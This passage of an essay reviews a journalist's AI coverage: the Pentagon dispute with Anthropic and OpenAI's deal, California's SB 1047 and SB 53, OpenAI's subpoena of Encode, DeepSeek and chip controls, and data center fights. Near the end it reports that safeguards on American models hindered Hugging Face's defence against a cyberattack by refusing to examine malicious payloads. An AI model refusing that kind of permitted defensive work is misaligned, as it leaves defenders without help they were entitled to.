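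In May 2024 OpenAI promised Media Manager, a tool that would let writers and artists say whether the company could train models on their work. Goldman was skeptical of this too, arguing in Fortune that the plan would not resolve AI's copyright crisis. OpenAI missed its target of having the tool ready by 2025. The legal question is still open. In *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, Law360 reported that 13 authors were asking to appeal a ruling that Meta could lawfully train on their books without consent. They pointed out that judges had already disagreed on the issue.

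### The Pentagon dispute

Goldman's biggest scoop about a lab came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but its terms barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and the company refused a day early, according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

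On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never put on an American company. That afternoon, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was close to its own deal with the Pentagon.

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported what Altman told employees at a meeting, citing one person who was there and a written summary that Fortune had seen. Altman said OpenAI could build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its real-world use. He said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI would choose which models to deploy, and would run them only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones. Altman also said the government was willing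 to write OpenAI's "red lines" into the contract, including bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Fortune's first version of the article said that nobody had signed the contract yet. Altman announced the deal a few hours later, and Fortune updated the text and headline. The original report proved largely accurate. In a public statement that Fortune quoted the next day, OpenAI said it kept "full discretion over our safety stack" and would deploy its models through the cloud.

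That statement confirms what Altman told his staff, but it is OpenAI's description of a contract that outsiders couldn't read. As Goldman noted, the limits he described were essentially the ones the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted them from OpenAI because officials disliked Anthropic more than its terms. An OpenAI official said at the meeting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's wording was weaker. At least some of it could have been stronger, since OpenAI renegotiated the contract within days and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the new surveillance language was a significant improvement, though it did not address autonomous weapons, according to Fortune.

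Altman admitted that the deal had been "definitely rushed". According to Business Today (2026), he told staff at a later meeting that operational decisions belonged to the government. OpenAI could therefore control what its models would do, but not how the military used the results.

In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026), published in Eye on AI on March 5, Goldman argued that a handful of executives and officials hold too much power over AI. Governments had done little to regulate it, so safety depended on voluntary promises and on cooperation between rivals. She quoted a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". She asked how much cooperation anyone could expect from companies whose leaders felt this way.

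Her stronger evidence was how competition had already changed the companies' policies. Anthropic had dropped a promise to unilaterally hold back a new model if it didn't know how to make the model safe. OpenAI had removed explicit bans on military uses in 2024. Altman's remarks to staff support the same point, because he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The feud is weaker evidence, since the two companies had tested the safety of each other's models while already competing hard.

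Anthropic's behavior also fits poorly with an argument about competition, because the company gave up a large customer rather than drop two of its limits. Goldman was less careful with Leike than she had been in 2024. She now wrote in her own voice that OpenAI had shifted its focus from safety research to products, and cited his post as support, though she mentioned that he had since joined Anthropic.

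Two days later, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, also resigned. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, also quoted OpenAI's reply that its red lines ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

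Kalinowski's complaint was narrower than some coverage implied. She later said her issue was that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined", AFP reported in *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). She said she had deep respect for Altman and did not object to all national security work. OpenAI also objected to how the press described her job, telling The Decoder that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within robotics and had not run the whole division. Goldman's article described her duties correctly, although "robotics leader" in the headline could suggest that she ran the division.

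The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is now in the courts. Goldman's March 5 newsletter did not discuss the courts as a check on either side. Hegseth formally designated the company on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Claude was hard to replace quickly. Goldman's newsletter summarized a Washington Post report that the military was using it in the war with Iran through a targeting system built by the software company Palantir.

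Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk on separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

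Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

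## Reporting on AI laws, China and data center towns

In 2024 California tried to write into law the kind of safety promises that OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily. Goldman began covering the attempt that July. Some opponents told her that regulation would help China take the lead in AI, and she later heard versions of that argument in Washington and in a Michigan farm town.

### SB 1047

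Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, aimed SB 1047 at a handful of companies. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and publish a safety plan. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

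Wiener compared the two sides of the fight over the bill to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Goldman (2024) thought this made a serious disagreement sound like a turf war. Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill. Its opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun.

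The opponents' best argument was that the law should regulate what people do with AI. A developer can't foresee every change a customer makes to a model, they said, so the bill would make it fear liability for other people's conduct. Ng told Goldman he would rather see a law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with such harms. He also said the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to reduce the risk.

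Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who had criticized the extinction warnings a year earlier, fit neither camp. He approved of making developers more accountable but said the bill overlooked public bodies, charities and groups of researchers who train models together. However, few of these organizations could have spent $100 million on one model.

Goldman again noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, but she was less thorough about the other side's funding. For example, she introduced Li only as a Stanford professor, although a16z had reportedly invested in Li's new startup.

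Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had argued that companies were already testing their models under President Biden's executive order and that a future president could revoke it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Goldman's article describes the July draft, which Wiener softened the following month. He dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). The final bill still created a smaller Board of Frontier Models.

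Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Brice (2024) covered the decision for Fortune in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. He wrote that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to a large model doing basic tasks. He had a point, but a developer knows a model's size before training it, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

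### SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoena

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the largest developers would have to write, publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the state would not specify what the plan had to contain. Developers must also report serious safety incidents. Late amendments gave those with revenue below $500 million lighter reporting duties, according to a later Assembly analysis. SB 1047 would have stopped a company from releasing a model that was too dangerous, whereas SB 53 mostly requires it to follow a policy it writes itself.

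On October 10, 2025, less than two weeks after the signing, Goldman reported that Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, was accusing OpenAI of intimidation. Encode had worked on SB 53. A California State Senate press release shows that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had campaigned for SB 1047 in an earlier job. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home in August as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

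OpenAI had issued it in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin believed the company was using that case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating SB 53. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, he told Goldman (2025) that he had kept quiet until Newsom signed the bill so the quarrel wouldn't distract from it.

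OpenAI referred Goldman to a post by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards.

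Kwon published the subpoena's list of requests, and the blogger thezvi, a fierce critic of OpenAI, copied it in full in *OpenAI #15*. Most of the nine requests concern Musk, Encode's funding or OpenAI's structure. The seventh asks for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any that involve Musk. Calvin was right about what OpenAI had demanded. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill, even those that didn't involve Musk, for a lawsuit about its own restructuring.

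Calvin was also right that OpenAI had tried to change the bill. It had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's AI code of practice. By Kwon's account, OpenAI had signed the EU code and was testing its models with the federal government's AI center, so it stood to benefit from the change. OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not opposed the bill outright.

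OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. Encode had taken a side in the lawsuit by filing a brief, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask about any links to Musk. But Particle News, a news aggregator, counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, six of which were not involved in the case. If that count is correct, Encode's brief can't explain why the others were subpoenaed. Nothing in Goldman's article suggests that Musk funded Encode, and Calvin said Musk did not.

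Goldman also quoted Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. His post shows that at least one senior employee was uneasy, though he did not appear to know why the company had acted. Encode refused to hand over documents. Calvin said OpenAI never responded, and Kwon later said the time for gathering evidence had ended.

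### What Altman told Congress

In May 2023, Sam Altman had himself urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Goldman noted in her SB 1047 article that many people had been suspicious of this, since rules that only rich companies can afford to follow may protect those companies from competitors.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing that Goldman covered for Fortune. He said it would be disastrous for US leadership if companies needed government approval to release their models, though he had earlier proposed this kind of approval himself. He still accepted some regulation, provided it didn't slow the country down. By 2025 OpenAI had strong Chinese competitors and the US president wanted fewer rules, so Altman may have changed his mind, seen a better chance of avoiding regulation, or both.

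OpenAI also wanted one federal system in place of separate state laws. Congress hadn't passed one, so blocking state laws would have left OpenAI with fewer rules to follow. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In Goldman's April 2026 article, critics accused Altman's "New Deal" of "regulatory nihilism." One way to test the charge is to ask whether a company that calls for sweeping change later will accept a binding rule now. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and sought a way around parts of SB 53, so the suspicion was reasonable. But "nihilism" is too strong for a company that had signed the EU's code and let government institutes test its models. OpenAI's record suggests that it prefers voluntary or federal arrangements to state laws.

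In March 2026, Goldman reported that Trump had chosen Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison for a technology advisory council and had left out Altman and Musk.

### Open models, DeepSeek and chips

The race with China connects Goldman's stories about open-weight models with those about computer chips. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, on the theory that labs without enough of them will fall behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one, and let anyone download its weights. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model had cost less than $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases.

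Goldman wrote in Fortune that month that DeepSeek had strengthened the case for open models. This was awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept the weights of their best models secret. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that the bill would stifle open-source developers and help China, and a Chinese lab had now released one of the world's best models for free.

Both sides of the argument over American chip export controls could cite R1. Opponents could say that the controls had failed, or had led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Supporters could answer that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips and would have done better with more of them. In August 2025 Goldman reported that DeepSeek had adapted its new model, V3.1, to Chinese-made chips. This was stronger evidence for the opponents, because American restrictions do less harm to a country that can rely on its own chips. But the evidence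 was limited, because running a model on domestic chips is easier than training one on them.

Export controls also don't stop American companies from downloading Chinese models. After Goldman had left, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used one in July 2026 while defending itself against a cyberattack, because the safeguards on American models hindered its response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads". His company's business depends on open models and he opposes restrictions on them, but he was describing a practical problem. The lack of safeguards also helps attackers, though Delangue says they already have such tools.

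Another drawback of closed models is that the company selling access can change them without telling customers, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version. In one of her last stories for Fortune, Goldman reported that Anthropic had covertly limited what its model Claude Fable 5 could do, and backed down after critics objected.

### Three towns

The Trump administration also cites competition with China as a reason to build data centers quickly. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to speed up permits for large projects. Goldman's March 2026 feature covered one of the largest, Meta's $27 billion site in Louisiana. That month, Goldman described in *AI Side Notes* trips to two more rural communities, in Michigan and Texas, where developers planned to build on farmland. The Texas story, about a $10 billion project, two mayors and a divided small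 town, appeared on Fortune's *Data centers* page on June 16.

Of the three stories, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) is the most useful for understanding why local opposition often fails. The site is 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township. The developer, Related Digital, had agreed to buy the land by May 2025, months before the township saw a proposal. Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office had approached OpenAI about a Michigan site that February, though Goldman found no evidence that they discussed Saline.

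In September the township's planning commission rejected the rezoning, and its board then voted 4–1 against it. On September 12, two days after the board's vote, Related Digital and the landowners sued. They argued that the township had no land zoned for industry and was therefore illegally excluding a legitimate use. The township's lawyers advised it to settle. Its annual budget was about $1 million, its insurance would cover only part of the cost of a long case, and the developer might have avoided local zoning anyway by working with the University of Michigan.

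The township settled within weeks, in return for about $14 million in community benefits and for limits on noise, water use and expansion. OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate, their project to build AI infrastructure, and construction began in November. Because the township settled without formally rezoning the land, residents lost the chance to call a referendum. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road, tried to challenge the settlement, but a judge rejected her attempt in February 2026, partly because she had acted too late.

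Residents' objections and the companies' answers, as Goldman reported them, were these:

| Residents' objection | What the developer or Oracle promised |
| --- | --- |
| The site could drain or pollute private wells | Closed-loop cooling that uses about as much water as an office building |
| Paving farmland will cause flooding | Better control of stormwater than before |
| Electricity bills will rise | The project will pay for all its energy |
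| Diesel generators will pollute the air during power cuts | No specific answer in the article |
| The township will lose its farmland | About two-thirds of the campus will stay undeveloped |

The promise about water is easier to enforce than the one about bills, because the settlement limits water use, while bills depend partly on others. In Goldman's reporting, regulators and consumer advocates warned that special contracts between the power company, DTE, and data center developers could shift costs to other customers.

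Goldman presents the township's legal position fairly, including the view of the one board member who voted yes because she thought a lawsuit was unwinnable. But Goldman writes that residents "almost universally" opposed the project and cites no survey. Related Digital said some residents supported it.

The $16 billion cost that Goldman reported is correct, although Bridge Michigan later put it at $56 billion, which includes another $40 billion for Oracle to equip the buildings. Bridge Michigan also says work started in the spring, whereas Goldman describes trucks moving earth from November.

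Michigan exempts equipment for qualifying data centers from its 6% sales and use tax. If all $40 billion of the equipment qualified, the exemption would be worth $2.4 billion, or 16 years of the $150 million in annual taxes that the companies expect the project to generate. State officials expect about 450 permanent jobs.

Saline differed from other towns fighting data centers mainly in how fast it lost. A land-use scholar writing in Fortune (2026) counted more than 30 data centers proposed in Michigan in two years. Nationally, opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026). It found that conservatives and liberals objected to much the same things, such as electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks.

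In the May 7 edition of Fortune's Eye on AI, Goldman argued that both real grievances and conspiracy theories were driving the backlash. The distinction is useful because developers sometimes dismiss all local criticism as misinformation. Haushalter's worry about her well may prove unfounded, but engineers can test it by measuring the water, which they can't do with a rumor that the buildings exist to control the population.

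### Ground Level AI

When Goldman launched her newsletter, Ground Level AI, she talked to The Media Copilot about data centers, cybersecurity, job losses and public trust. She still covers the labs. In August 2026 the newsletter reported from the Black Hat security conference on OpenAI's first public account of the July incident at Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) cited the report.
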